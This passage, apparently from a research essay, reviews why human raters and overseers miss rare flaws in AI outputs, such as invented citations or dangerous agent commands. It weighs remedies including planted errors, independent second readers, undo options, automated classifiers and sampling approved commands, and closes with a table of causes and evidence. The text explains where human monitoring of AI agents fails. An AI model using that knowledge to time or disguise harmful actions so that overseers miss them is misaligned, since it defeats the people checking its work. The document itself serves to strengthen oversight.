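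Participants were told about the planted targets in advance, as an employer would probably have to tell its raters, and their criterion for reporting a target still dropped. The result suggests that a developer should plant errors if false alarms are quick to check and misses are serious. If every false alarm takes an expert an hour to resolve, a lower criterion may not be worth the money.

The developer has to keep planted errors away from users and, if it doesn't want them to affect the reward model, out of the training data. For agents, it can plant only the text of a dangerous command, as Anthropic did, so that nothing harmful runs. Planted errors with feedback can't also serve as anchor items, because they change the behaviour that anchors are meant to measure.

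### A second reader

If two raters each miss 30% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 9%. In practice, raters tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose every rater misses the same 20% of flaws and independently misses an eighth of the rest. Each still misses 30%, but both miss about 21%. Sending every answer to two people doubles the cost, and false alarms also rise if either person can flag an answer.

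Laboratory results on adding a second searcher are mixed. Chen and Howe cite work by Wolfe and colleagues in which a second searcher did little to offset the effect of rarity, because when one person missed a target, the other usually did too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a simulated mammogram experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets.

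Combining judgements by majority vote worked well for the experienced readers of AI text, who were usually right, but it worsened the results of Epping's students, who usually missed the rare cells. When most raters miss a flaw, one person's flag should be enough to trigger a closer check.

A second rater is likely to help most if she works differently from the first. For example, one could look up every reference while the other checks the doses. The second rater should also work without seeing the first rater's marks, because they might draw her attention to the same places.

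### Changing what people see and decide

Varying how a warning looks slowed habituation in the phone-app study but did not prevent it. An agent's request to delete files could look different from a request to read them and require a different action to approve. This can help with prompts, but a developer can't redesign an invented citation to make it stand out.

Letting people undo an answer is a simple way to recover some hasty misses, as Fleck and Mitroff showed, provided the action is reversible. Becker and colleagues list laboratory studies of more elaborate methods, none of which removed the effect of rarity. Researchers showed people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, presented each display in two halves or made people wait before answering.

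Taylor and colleagues did remove the effect by changing the question. They asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was there, and people often picked the real target when there was one. The effect returned when other researchers then asked people to decide whether the item they had picked really was a target. This might be less of a problem with citations, because the second step can be a search for the article instead of another judgement. A developer could ask every rater to name the most doubtful reference in each answer and have software look it up. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would catch at most one invented citation per answer.

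Asking for fewer but more important decisions should help overseers who approve out of habit, but the higher rejection rate for plans in Claude Code is only weak evidence for this. Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not help physicians classify heart sounds, though it seems like a way to slow people down at the right moment.

### Automated first checks

Software doesn't get bored, and in Anthropic's study the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. To find invented citations, a program can check every reference against a database of published articles. It will still miss citations of real articles that don't support the claim, and it may wrongly flag an obscure article missing from the database.

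An automated check also changes how common flaws are in the work people review. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. If software approves 95% of the safe commands and passes everything else to an overseer, she sees about 51 of every 1,000 commands, and the share that are dangerous rises from 0.1% to 2%. If the software instead blocks 89% of the dangerous commands and shows her all the others, only about one in 9,000 of the commands she sees is dangerous. She is then much less likely to notice a dangerous command, and she may trust the software to have caught it.

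The first arrangement is better for her attention, but she never sees the dangerous commands that the software approves by mistake. A developer can reduce this risk by sending her a random sample of the approved commands with some planted errors mixed in.

### Matching remedies to causes

For each cause of lost detection, the table lists the measures supported by some evidence. The last column shows whether anyone has tested each measure on people reviewing AI outputs.

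| Cause | Measure | Evidence | Tested on AI outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness and lapses | Breaks, mainly in fast work | Helped in Mackworth's laboratory; little effect on baggage screening at a normal pace | No |
| Rarity of the flaw | Planted errors of the same type, or bursts with feedback | Fewer misses in laboratory searches, sometimes with more false alarms | No |
| Hasty answers | A chance to undo | Fewer misses in a fast laboratory search | No |
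| Habituation to prompts | Varied appearance; time away | Slower decline and partial recovery with security warnings | No |
| Growing used to one model's style | Switching to another model | Ratings of some defective sentences fell when the speaker changed | No |
| A shifting standard | Repeated calibration with feedback | Essay markers converged, but without a comparison group | Partly: programmers fixed more defects after feedback, but practice may explain it |
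| One error hiding another | Removing the first error once found | Fewer second misses in a laboratory search | No |
| Habitual approval | Automated checks | A classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands and testers 13.6% | Yes |
| Habitual approval | Fewer, larger decisions | Users reject more plans than single commands | Usage data only |
| Misses that differ between raters | A second independent reader | Mixed results in laboratory searches | Partly: majority votes identified AI-written articles well, but the task was not finding errors |
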